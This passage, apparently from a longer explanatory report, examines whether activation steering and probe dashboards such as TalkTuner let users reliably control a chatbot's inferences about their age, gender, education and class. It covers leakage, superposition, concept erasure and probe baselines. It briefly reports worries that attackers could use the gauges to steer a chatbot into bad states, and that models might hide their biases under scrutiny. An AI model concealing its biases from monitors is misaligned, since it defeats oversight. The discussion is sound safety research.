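# Whether steering gives users reliable control over what an AI infers about them

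## What controlling an AI's inferences about its user would involve

Chatbots built on large language models fit their answers to the person they seem to be talking to, often based on cues that the person never meant to give. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe a man in their user study who wanted help choosing an outfit. He had told the chatbot nothing about his gender, and it kept suggesting dresses. He could see why, because a panel beside the chat window showed the system's current guesses about him, including that he was female. The full version of the panel also let people override a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

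Chen and colleagues report that the man would have welcomed a stereotyped answer, so long as it used the stereotype for men. He wanted to correct the model's guess about his gender, not remove gender from the advice. How far people can rely on such a control depends on whether choosing "male" makes the model treat the user as male from then on, and whether it also changes the model's other inferences about him. The panel works by changing numbers inside the model while it produces its reply, rather than by adding an instruction to the chat.

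### Reading and editing the user model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a study of the internal circuits of language models, defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. Those inferences can be wrong about the person and still shape the answers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) are concerned with who the model believes the user to be, which outside facts about the user can't settle. The label "female" was false of the man with the dresses but accurately described how the chatbot was treating him.

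If a language model has a user model, it exists in the activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing text, and not in a field for gender that an engineer wrote. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a vector called the residual stream, which then passes to the next layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the open model from Meta that Chen and colleagues used, this vector has 5,120 numbers at every token.

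A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an attribute from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Researchers find the weights by running the model on many conversations labelled with the user's attribute, then adjusting the weights until the total is high for, say, female users and low for everyone else. Chen and colleagues had no human conversations with suitable labels, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama role-play users of a given age, gender, education or class.

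*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that a model's inferences do not sit at any fixed place in the text, so researchers have to decide where to read them. Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and read the activations at its last token. Their probes picked the right label at least 94% of the time on conversations held out from training, though later work disputes what that figure means.

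Steering changes a model's activations rather than only reading them. Researchers take a steering vector, which is a direction with as many dimensions as the residual stream, and multiply it by a number called the steering strength. They then add the result to the activations during generation to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues took their steering vectors from the weights of a second set of probes, which they had trained at the end of the user's own message and which steered better than the first set. They added these vectors at ten of the model's layers, with a strength of 8, until the reply was complete.

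Directional ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. In theory, a user would choose ablation to stop the model from using gender at all, and steering to set gender to a particular value.

### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Shrink the residual stream from 5,120 numbers to two. Let the activations at some token be h = (2, 1), and let a probe for "male" use the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The probe's reading is the dot product of the two:

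v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Steering with strength 5 adds 5v, which is (3, 4):

h + 5v = (5, 5), with a reading of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along v, which is the reading times the direction, or 2v = (1.2, 1.6):

h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0

Suppose the probe turns a reading into a probability with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−reading)). The untouched activations then give an 88% chance that the user is male, the steered ones 99.9%, and the ablated ones 50%. A 50% probability is not quite the same as "unknown", because the later layers might process zero along v as an ordinary middle value rather than as missing information.

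Both edits leave the pair (0.8, −0.6) unchanged, since (5, 5) is that pair plus 7v. If everything else the model had inferred about the user lay in this unchanged part, steering would not alter any of it. Chen and colleagues assumed something close to this when they treated the four attributes as independent, and they list the assumption among their limitations.

Adding 5v to h raises the reading along v by exactly 5, whatever h was and whether or not the later layers use that direction to compose the answer. A confidence bar that jumps to 100% after steering is therefore no evidence about which clothes the chatbot will recommend next.

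### From a gauge to a dial

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, computer scientists at Harvard, came up with the idea of showing such readings to ordinary users. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces the idea to a conversation Viégas had with ChatGPT in 2023. Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked in Portuguese what she should wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. Portuguese usually requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed, so the grammar revealed ChatGPT's guess, which English would have hidden.

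Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, drew on the episode to propose that chatbots have an instrument panel, as cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers. The panel would show live readings of the chatbot's model of the user and its model of itself, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. A 53-year-old in London would want to know that the fashion advice they were getting was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. This would matter even more for medical or legal advice.

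They did not expect the readings to be steady, but they thought fluctuations would at least warn people that the system was confused about, say, whether it was talking to an adult or a child. Although gender bears on some requests, they were wary of it because automated guesses about it cause many problems. They called the whole argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

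That essay was mostly about letting users see what an AI infers about them. TalkTuner, a prototype that Chen and colleagues built with Viégas and Wattenberg and described in 2024, added controls for changing those inferences. Its panel tracks four user attributes.

| Attribute | Values on the panel |
|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult |
| Gender | male, female |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college and beyond |
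| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper |

Every attribute starts at "unknown". As the conversation continues, a bar shows the leading value for each attribute with a confidence between 0 and 100%, and the user can click to see the other values. The user can also "pin" a value at 100% with the right arrow beside the bar, or at 0% with the left arrow. The chatbot then regenerates its answer under steering, and the pin stays on until the user turns it off. The team also tried a non-binary gender category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Male and female have separate probes, so the system can still represent a user as neither, or as strongly both.

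The designers label the pin "100%", but pinning performs the same addition as in the worked example, with longer vectors and at ten layers. That addition doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the pinned attribute as certain. Chen and colleagues presented TalkTuner as a prototype for exploring a design, and wrote that they did not expect to find a perfectly reliable internal model.

By the following year, the argument also included control. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) compared the move from monitoring to control with the introduction of the altimeter and artificial horizon in aircraft, and suggested that steerable dashboards might matter most for vulnerable users such as children.

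Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, made the case to general readers in *The Atlantic* in 2025. Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* includes the central passage, in which he tests the panel by asking for a baby-shower gift. The panel shows him as young, female and middle-class, and the chatbot suggests diapers and wipes. When he adds that the party is on the Upper East Side of Manhattan, the panel changes to upper-class and the chatbot suggests Gucci Baby and Cartier. He then explains that the baby is his boss's and that he will be coming by subway from the factory in Queens where he works. The panel changes to working-class and male, and the chatbot suggests a blanket or a thank-you note.

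Zittrain draws policy conclusions from this. Models pick up stereotypes from their training data and act on them, and a person who sees only one answer can't know what somebody else would have got. A live display would expose the difference. He also worries about commercial uses. In a passage that Weaver quotes, a car dealership's sales assistant chats with a buyer until it has a firm idea of how much the buyer is ready to spend. He suggests that people could ask or demand that operators disclose what their models assume and let users correct "misimpressions" as they form. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Zittrain directs, quotes him going further: where researchers can measure a model's generalizations accurately, they can "try to insist" that the model believe something different. His case for visibility doesn't depend on that succeeding, but a right to correct misimpressions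 is worth little if the correction doesn't work.

One Slashdot reader objected that words such as "belief" and "judgment" attribute intent to what are only statistical correlations. That may well be right about the words, but a user might still reasonably want to change a correlation that determines whether an AI suggests Cartier or a thank-you note.

### Words, stored notes and activations

A user who wants to correct a chatbot can also just tell it. Typing "I'm a man" takes little effort and works with any chatbot, and the user knows exactly what he has asked for. Chen and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting steering as well. A typed statement stays in the chat log, which a company may store and use for training, while editing the activations leaves the log unchanged. Models also lose track of what people told them earlier, as three participants in the TalkTuner study noticed, and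 repeating the facts at every turn uses up some of the limited text a model can process. Chen and colleagues also argued that steering can change properties that instructions cannot. Their evidence came from other groups' experiments, one of which concerned a model's honesty, a different kind of property from a user's gender.

A second method is to edit the notes that other systems keep between sessions, or their written profile of the user. These edits can outlast a single chat, and the user can read what he is changing. Some evidence suggests that they also affect the model's internals. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of recommender systems that describe each user in plain language, found that edits to the description moved the activations smoothly and in a consistent direction. But the activations grouped users by the phrasing of their profiles,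 and these groups matched the genres that people had actually reviewed no better than chance. Changes in the activations were therefore a poor guide to whether the model understood the person better.

Deleting one entry also leaves whatever the other entries imply. If a user deletes her age but leaves entries about her grandchildren and pension, a model can probably still estimate her age. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of AI agents with lasting memory, illustrates this with a test in which researchers give a model only the accumulated summaries of past sessions and ask it for 24 facts about the user, including age, sex and location.

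Steering acts later, on the numbers the model computes from the conversation and the notes together, so it needs no new text and leaves no record in the chat. It also requires more trust from the user, because nobody can read a vector of 5,120 numbers to check that the control's label is accurate. Only someone with access to the running model can add the vector, so customers of a commercial chatbot would depend on the company to offer the control. The cues behind the original guess also remain in the conversation, and the model continues to use them while the steering vector pushes the other way.

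### What would count as reliable

A user who pins the AI's inference about his gender to "male" needs the edit to take effect without changing what the AI infers about his other attributes. The edit also has to work on nearly every prompt and persist when the conversation pushes the AI toward a different inference.

An edit takes effect if it changes what the model does. A changed reading on the panel doesn't show this, because the edit moves the reading by arithmetic regardless. Researchers test for an effect in two main ways. They can ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user and measure how often the edit changes its answer to the chosen value, which is called the flip rate. Or they can compare ordinary replies with and without the edit, which is closer to what the user cares about but harder to score.

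A control can cause two kinds of unwanted change. Leakage is a change in the model's inferences about attributes the user did not ask to change, as when a man pins his gender as "male" and the model starts to treat him as richer. A side effect is a change in the model's general behaviour, such as worse arithmetic or more refusals. A control has high selectivity if it changes its target and little else.

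The demand about prompts is stricter than it looks, because experiments usually report average success rates, while a user needs the control to work throughout his own conversation. If a control works on 90% of prompts and, for simplicity, its failures are independent, it will fail at least once in ten turns about 65% of the time. At 99%, the figure is still about 10%. The user may not notice a failure, since the panel looks the same whether or not the pin worked.

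Pressure can be innocent, such as a long conversation full of details that support the old guess, or deliberate. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023 that a malicious user could watch the gauges to push a chatbot into a bad state more quickly, but thought the benefits of a display would outweigh this risk. According to Weaver, participants at a 2025 Harvard workshop also worried about malicious use, and that models might start to hide their biases once they were under scrutiny. The hardest test comes from an adaptive adversary, a tester who knows how the control works and chooses inputs to make it fail.

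Supporters of steering can argue that it gives people direct control over assumptions they could otherwise neither see nor change. Chen and colleagues changed the chatbot's answers in the intended direction on most of their test questions, and Holmov and colleagues, using a newer method on Llama-3.1-8B, flipped the chosen attribute 78% of the time. Sceptics can reply that the same edits by Holmov and colleagues flipped the other attributes 37% of the time on average. They can also point out that in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given only the wording of the conversations matched TalkTuner's reading probes, so a control labelled "gender" may not show the inference the model is using and may well change several others.

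## Theory: why changing one attribute can change others

In the two-dimensional example above, steering left everything at right angles to the "male" direction alone. Whether pinning gender disturbs a chatbot's guess about income therefore depends, to begin with, on whether the two directions meet at right angles. Sceptics expect that they don't. Their entanglement objection runs like this:

1. A language model represents each attribute it infers about a user as a direction in its activations.
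2. The directions for different attributes overlap, meaning that they don't all meet at right angles.
3. Adding a steering vector along one direction moves the reading on every direction that overlaps with it.
4. Later layers use those other readings to compose the answer.
5. So pinning one attribute also changes how the model treats the user in other respects.

If the directions for two attributes overlap, it follows arithmetically that steering along one changes the reading for the other. The rest of the argument depends on the model and the attributes, and defenders of steering have a good reply to the concern about overlap, at least for attributes that are barely related.

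### Attributes as directions

Researchers call the first premise the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, it explains why a linear probe can read an attribute and why adding a vector can change that attribute. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of large language model theory, cites as evidence a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. A simple probe along this direction separated true statements from false ones across many topics.

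The linear representation hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives Park and colleagues' formal definition for yes-or-no attributes. One of its conditions, "causal selectivity", requires that moving along the direction for one attribute leave the probability of another unchanged. If gender and income met that condition, there would be no leakage between them. The entanglement objection therefore depends on a weaker version, in which the direction for an attribute may also carry other information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", and evidence for one version does not necessarily support another.

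A single direction may not capture some attributes well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering worked more reliably where the training examples gave similar directions and where positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the resulting direction. Braun concluded that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates what the model represents.

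### Crowding

The usual reason for expecting overlap is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the model represents, from a user's age to whether the text is in French. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks. When most features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and eventually five as the points of a pentagon. Neighboring points are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Because none of these cosines is zero, pushing along any one feature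 also moves the other four.

Networks can tolerate this because interference does harm mainly when several overlapping features are active at once, which seldom happens if they are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that features that are common, important or need high precision tend to get directions with less interference. A user's gender or age might be one of these features, since it bears on so many conversations, but the theory doesn't establish this.

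### How much leaks

Let v be the steering vector and u the direction of a probe for some other attribute, both of length 1. Before steering, the probe's reading is u·h. Afterwards it is

u·(h + av) = u·h + a(u·v)

where a is the steering strength. For vectors of length 1, the dot product u·v is the cosine of the angle between them, so the other reading shifts by a × cos(u, v).

Take a strength of 8, the setting that Chen and colleagues used, and suppose that "male" and "upper class" have a cosine of 0.3. The class reading rises by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. If both readings started at zero, or 50%, the logistic conversion gives the following:

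| Steering strength | Pinned attribute | Other attribute, cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 92% |
| 16 | above 99.99% | 99% |

Above a strength of about 3, the reading for the pinned attribute can rise only a little more, while the reading for the other attribute keeps rising. If the cosine is negative, the other reading falls by the same amount instead. A designer who increases the strength to make a pin hold therefore mostly adds leakage, at least as the probes measure it.

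Defenders can reply that a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than is typical for unrelated directions in a large space. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of 1/√d. For 5,120 dimensions, that is about 0.014. At strength 8, a cosine of 0.014 moves the other reading by 0.11, which changes the probability from 50% to 53%. Even among 10,000 random directions, the one closest to v would have a cosine of only about 0.056. A pentagon in two dimensions is therefore a misleading picture of a real model, and crowding by itself should cause little leakage.

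The reply depends on a model's directions spreading over all 5,120 dimensions, and they may not. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that activations in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, varied appreciably along only about 60. Random directions confined to 60 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.13, so steering at strength 8 would move the other reading from 50% to 74%. But Venkatesh and Kurapath used 200 prompts, and with one activation vector per prompt the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model. The true number is probably much higher than 60.

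The defenders also have some direct support. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along random directions as a control, which changed an AI judge's scores for the replies by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Learned directions had far larger side effects, so these effects seem to come from what the learned directions have in common.

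### Correlated attributes

Income and education are correlated in the world and in the text a model learns from. Limited space in the model shouldn't make their representations overlap, though. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), toy models readily overlap features that rarely occur together but avoid overlapping correlated ones, which would interfere constantly because they are often active at the same time.

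Even so, the steering vector can mix attributes that the model represents separately. Suppose the model represents education and income along perpendicular directions e and i, and 70% of graduates in the training conversations have high incomes, compared with 30% of non-graduates. A common way to build an education vector is to subtract the average activations of non-graduates from those of graduates. The result is e + 0.4i, because high incomes are 40 percentage points more common among graduates. The cosine between this vector and i is 0.4/√1.16, or 0.37, so steering education at strength 8 also raises the income reading by about 3.

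*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which splits the direction that best predicts an attribute into two parts. One part distinguishes people within each group of a second attribute, and the other comes only from the association between the two attributes. Balancing the training conversations, so that graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be rich, removes the second part. In the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues used, a model playing an upper-class user may well have given that user a degree without being told to.

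Balanced data can't prevent leakage if the model infers income from education. Even a vector that encoded only education would then raise the income estimate, just as typing "I have a degree" probably would. This counts as leakage whether or not the user wants it, and it is debatable whether it is a fault. A user correcting a false guess about her education might want everything that followed from the guess to change too. Another user might pin "college" only to get more technical explanations, and would be annoyed to get more expensive recommendations as well.

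### Removing the overlap

The standard repair is to subtract from v the part that lies along u:

v′ = v − cos(u, v) × u

The new vector is at right angles to u, so adding it leaves the other reading exactly where it was. The price is a weaker effect on the target. Per unit of strength, the target's reading used to rise by 1, and now it rises by

v·v′ = 1 − cos²(u, v)

In the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8). If the other attribute lies along u = (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0.8. The repaired vector is (0.6, 0), and adding it raises the target's reading by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 1 for the unrepaired v. With a cosine of 0.3, the rise would be 0.91. The repair therefore weakens the intended change only slightly when the attributes barely overlap, but much more when they overlap heavily, which is when it is most needed.

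A designer can turn up the strength to compensate. At a cosine of 0.8, the designer needs a strength of about 22 to match the original effect of strength 8. The vector added to the activations then has a length of 13.3 instead of 8, and this larger push can shift attributes that the repair didn't cover. Protecting several attributes at once weakens the effect further. With three that are perpendicular to one another and each have a cosine of 0.5 with v, only a quarter of the effect remains. The repair also requires a good probe for every attribute worth protecting.

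### What later layers do to a clean edit

Even if the repair works perfectly at the layer where the system adds the vector, later layers still process the result. Those layers are nonlinear, so the effect of a change depends on what else is in the activations.

Imagine that one layer holds separate, perpendicular readings for age and education, and that a later layer computes income as

income = max(0, age + education − 1)

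When a user's age reading is 1 and education reading is 0, income is 0. Raising education by 1 raises income to 1, but if the age reading is 0, the same edit leaves income at 0. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since an adult with a degree is likely to earn more than a schoolchild with advanced interests. However, it means that the same clean edit to education changes income in one conversation and not in another.

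More generally, a small edit shifts the reading on u at a later layer by roughly a × u·(Jv), where J is the matrix that describes how small changes at the steering layer alter the later layer's activations. This shift can be large even when u·v is zero, and J changes from prompt to prompt.

Ong and colleagues found signs of this in real models, though they studied behaviors such as thoroughness, not user attributes. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so if it determined side effects, steering A would affect B just as steering B affects A. But in Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Across their three models, the cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained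 23%. Knowing that two vectors are nearly perpendicular is therefore little help in predicting what adding one of them will do.

### Erasing an attribute

Directional ablation usually isn't enough to make a model ignore a user's gender altogether, as Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) explained in *Null It Out*. After they removed the direction a classifier used, they could often train a new classifier to recover the attribute from another direction. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it relied on, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than chance.

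Each round of iterative projection also removes any other information that lay along the deleted direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) tried to erase information about 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. Twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360 dimensions, while their own method deleted 17. After the twenty rounds, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than the simplest guess.

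LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) relies on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss (the usual kind of penalty for training probes), a linear predictor does at least as badly on the real data as it would if each person's activations were replaced by their group's average. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes everyone's activations identical, so the best prediction is a constant.

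Hiding an attribute from linear predictors therefore means making the groups' average activations equal. Many transformations do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, then finds the part correlated with the attribute, undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part. In a model with many layers, engineers have to fit the erasers one layer at a time, in order, because each eraser changes the activations that reach the next layer. Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting them all on the original model and switching them on together may leave some of the attribute behind.

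The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose activations are −1 or +1 equally often for men and always 0 for women. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee applies, yet the rule "male if the number is not zero" is always right. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle apply such a rule. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting an attribute against every nonlinear method, without severely damaging the rest of the activations, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in something like encrypted form.

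*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the general problem largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, claim more success with a method that reshapes the activations gradually, measuring nonlinear dependence at each step. They also report that erasure removed less of the useful information in more capable models, whose representations kept attributes better separated. That is mildly encouraging for steering, although their evidence comes from embeddings (vectors that summarize a whole text) and not from chatbots generating a reply. The best way to test such claims is to try to recover the erased attributes, as discussed later.

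### Why erasure takes legitimate information with it

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a system that screens CVs. An engineer erases gender so that it can't affect decisions, and the system gets worse at recognizing professions because some are mostly male or mostly female. The loss can be small. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from short biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

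He and colleagues proved that some conflict is unavoidable whenever two yes-or-no attributes are associated. Go back to the users of whom half are graduates, with high incomes for 70% of the graduates and 30% of the others. Let the model hold an education score of 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. The average score is then 0.7 among high earners and 0.3 among low earners. Erasing income requires these averages to be equal, which leaves two possibilities:

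- The eraser flattens the education score until it no longer distinguishes graduates from non-graduates.
- The eraser shifts the scores, for example by subtracting 0.4 from every high earner's. High-earning graduates now score 0.6 and low-earning graduates score 1, so anyone who knows that a user is a graduate can read her income from the score.

He and colleagues showed that this choice is unavoidable for any linear score, and that a version of it remains even for a perfect eraser, one that also blocks nonlinear methods. Their experiments used images of faces and chest X-rays, but the proof applies to vectors from any source. The result matters for chatbots because a user's education is often plain from the conversation. After income is erased from the activations, the model could still work it out by combining the activations with the user's education.

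Designers can still choose which loss to accept. Holsteg and colleagues' method, SPLICE, erases one attribute while preserving the linear association between the activations and a second attribute that the designer names. They proved that this makes no difference if someone later retrains a linear classifier without restrictions on its weights, but it can matter for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The method of He and colleagues instead removes income information among people with the same education, and leaves whatever their education implies about their income. A user who selects "Ignore my income" could reasonably mean either, so the designer of that button would have to choose one.

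*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a less severe limit, based on information theory. After perfect erasure, the activations can retain at most the information that remains in the originals once the attribute is known. If the activations fully determine a two-valued attribute and its values are equally common, this maximum is just one bit below the original total. In theory, then, perfect erasure need not do much damage. But the bound assumes a finite set of possible activations, an eraser can't always reach it, and it counts all information equally, whether or not users care about it.

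### Whether there is one right direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that researchers can't identify a unique "gender direction" from a model's behavior alone, though the argument so far has assumed there is one. Let J now describe how small changes in the activations alter the model's output. If some direction w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then steering with v + w gives the same output as steering with a vector v. There are infinitely many such vectors, and researchers can't distinguish them by output alone.

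For a user this is harmless in one respect, since equivalent vectors would give her the same answers and the same leakage. But it can mislead an engineer who uses cosine similarity to check for leakage. Suppose v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with u, and the engineer adds a component w of length 3 that is perpendicular to both and has no effect on the output. The cosine falls to 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, so the vector appears much less likely to leak, although its effect on the output is unchanged.

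The proof is weaker than the paper's language suggests. It holds only where the model is approximately linear, and it requires a w that has no effect on any prompt, even though J differs between prompts. In their experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and classifiers that scored the text showed almost no difference. But in one of the two models, the added vector changed the raw output scores about as much as steering itself did (40.9 against 43.7 for formality in Qwen2.5-3B). The added vectors therefore did affect the output, and the classifiers were too coarse to detect it.

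Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. So a vector's success at changing its target is poor evidence that it is the only direction for that target, or that another equally successful vector would affect other attributes in the same way.

### When leakage must occur

Under the linear approximation, a steering vector v also changes the reading of another attribute on a given prompt unless u·(Jv) is exactly zero. An arbitrary vector will almost never meet that condition, so some side effect is normal. A designer who knows J can choose v to meet it, and each reading she protects removes one dimension from the space of vectors she can choose from. TalkTuner's panel has ten readings besides the two for gender, so protecting them all imposes ten constraints, which are easy to satisfy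 in 5,120 dimensions.

There are ten constraints for each prompt, however, because J changes with the conversation. If every prompt added ten independent constraints, 512 prompts would use up all 5,120 dimensions, and no vector could change only the target attribute on every prompt. Real prompts surely have a lot in common, so the constraints would repeat and the leaks into other attributes might be tiny. But most steering systems use a single fixed vector, which isn't generally guaranteed to change only one attribute throughout a conversation.

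The formulas don't give the size of the leaks in a particular chatbot, which depends on the overlap between the directions its designers chose, how its later layers combine them, and how closely the model associates the attributes. That association may be stronger or weaker than the one among real people. Engineers can estimate some of this from the model's weights and from ordinary conversations, but a cosine of 0.3 between two directions can occur with serious leakage in one model and almost none in another.

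## Probing studies: whether the displayed inference is the one the model uses

A control that changes only one attribute is still of little use if the panel shows the wrong inference. People decide what to correct by looking at the panel, which shows only a probe reading. For the man who got dresses, that reading could have reflected his actual gender, what the model would say if asked his gender, or whatever in the activations made it suggest dresses. To help him get better clothing advice, the reading had to relate to the last of these.

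| What a reading could report | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Who the user is | Compare it with the user's own account |
| What the model would say if asked | Ask the model |
| What drives the model's answers | Edit the representation and see whether the answers change |

Most published probe accuracies measure agreement with a label for who the user is, and in TalkTuner's case the users were fictional.

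### What TalkTuner's accuracy measures

Chen and colleagues used 80% of their role-played conversations to train the reading probes, which produce the panel's confidence bars. They trained one probe for each value of each attribute at every layer of Llama-2-Chat-13B. On the other 20% of conversations, the probes at the best layer picked the assigned label 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

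The researchers told GPT-3.5 or Llama to play a user with a given attribute, and they counted a probe's answer as correct if it matched that attribute. For a male user, they also asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". A probe could therefore score well by detecting phrases like "my wife" or "my beard", whether or not the model being probed had inferred anything from them.

Probe accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy would rise whether the model was passing along a conclusion about the user or just telltale words. The probes read the last token of an appended sentence, the word "is". In the earliest layers, the activations there hold little besides that word, and information about the conversation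 arrives only as later layers copy it forward from other tokens.

Viégas (2024), one of TalkTuner's designers, raised the same problem in slides for a talk. She described a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", whom the probe classifies as wealthy, and asked whether the probe captures attributes of users or "merely the attributes of their words". A user who polishes Rolls-Royces for a living would be a good test, because they would mention the same car without owning one. Zittrain's baby-shower conversation doesn't settle the question, since the words "factory" and "subway" alone could have changed the panel's readings.

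### The wording floor

In his October 2026 preprint, *How High Is 0.6?*, independent researcher Pranjal Garg argues that a probe's score means little until one knows what a simple classifier would score on the same text. He calls that second score the floor. To measure the floor for TalkTuner, he reduced each released conversation to weighted counts of its words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. He then trained ordinary classifiers on the counts, without using a language model.

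| Attribute | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval. The control probes, which supply the steering vectors, all score below the floor's central estimate, but only those for age and education fall clearly outside the interval. The largest lead for a reading probe is two points, on gender, or about ten of the 480 conversations on which Chen and colleagues tested that probe.

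Garg also expresses each score as a share of the room left above the floor:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full text. Garg can't estimate it, so he sets it at 1 here. For gender, the rounded figures give a share of (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. For education, the share is negative. With so little room above the floor, a one-point change in either score changes the share a lot, and Garg prefers to compare the raw numbers.

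He then looked for the source of the cues. Classifiers given only the user's side of the conversation did about as well (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in the role-played user's messages, not the assistant's replies. When he trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. That seems right for age and status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. It isn't convincing for gender, where they reached only 0.77, so Llama's conversations may contain fewer cues about gender.

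When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read the conversations and judge the user's age group, it agreed with the assigned label 88% of the time, compared with 98% for Garg's word-count classifier. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring groups, such as children and adolescents. The trained classifiers had probably learned this dataset's boundaries between age groups, which GPT-4 had no way to learn. If so, some of the 98% reflects quirks of the dataset and has little to do with age.

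Garg states that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that Llama has a user model, because the conversations were written to make the attribute visible. A model that represents its user in detail and one that doesn't represent the user at all could both get these scores. Distinguishing them would require data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Some probes pass this sort of test. Garg applied it to the "truth direction" probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probes scored 0.97, while a word-counting classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49, which is about chance. Wording learned from one topic did not help with the other, so the probes must have picked up something else. A similar result for user attributes would be much better evidence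 than 98% on held-out role-play.

### Do the probes carry over to natural conversations?

Holmov and colleagues ran a transfer test of roughly this kind on three open models, though not on TalkTuner's own probes. They trained one set of probes on activations from everyday tasks preceded by a greeting that stated a user attribute, and another set on activations from natural conversations. Then they tested each set on both kinds of data. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common values of an attribute equally.

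| Probes trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
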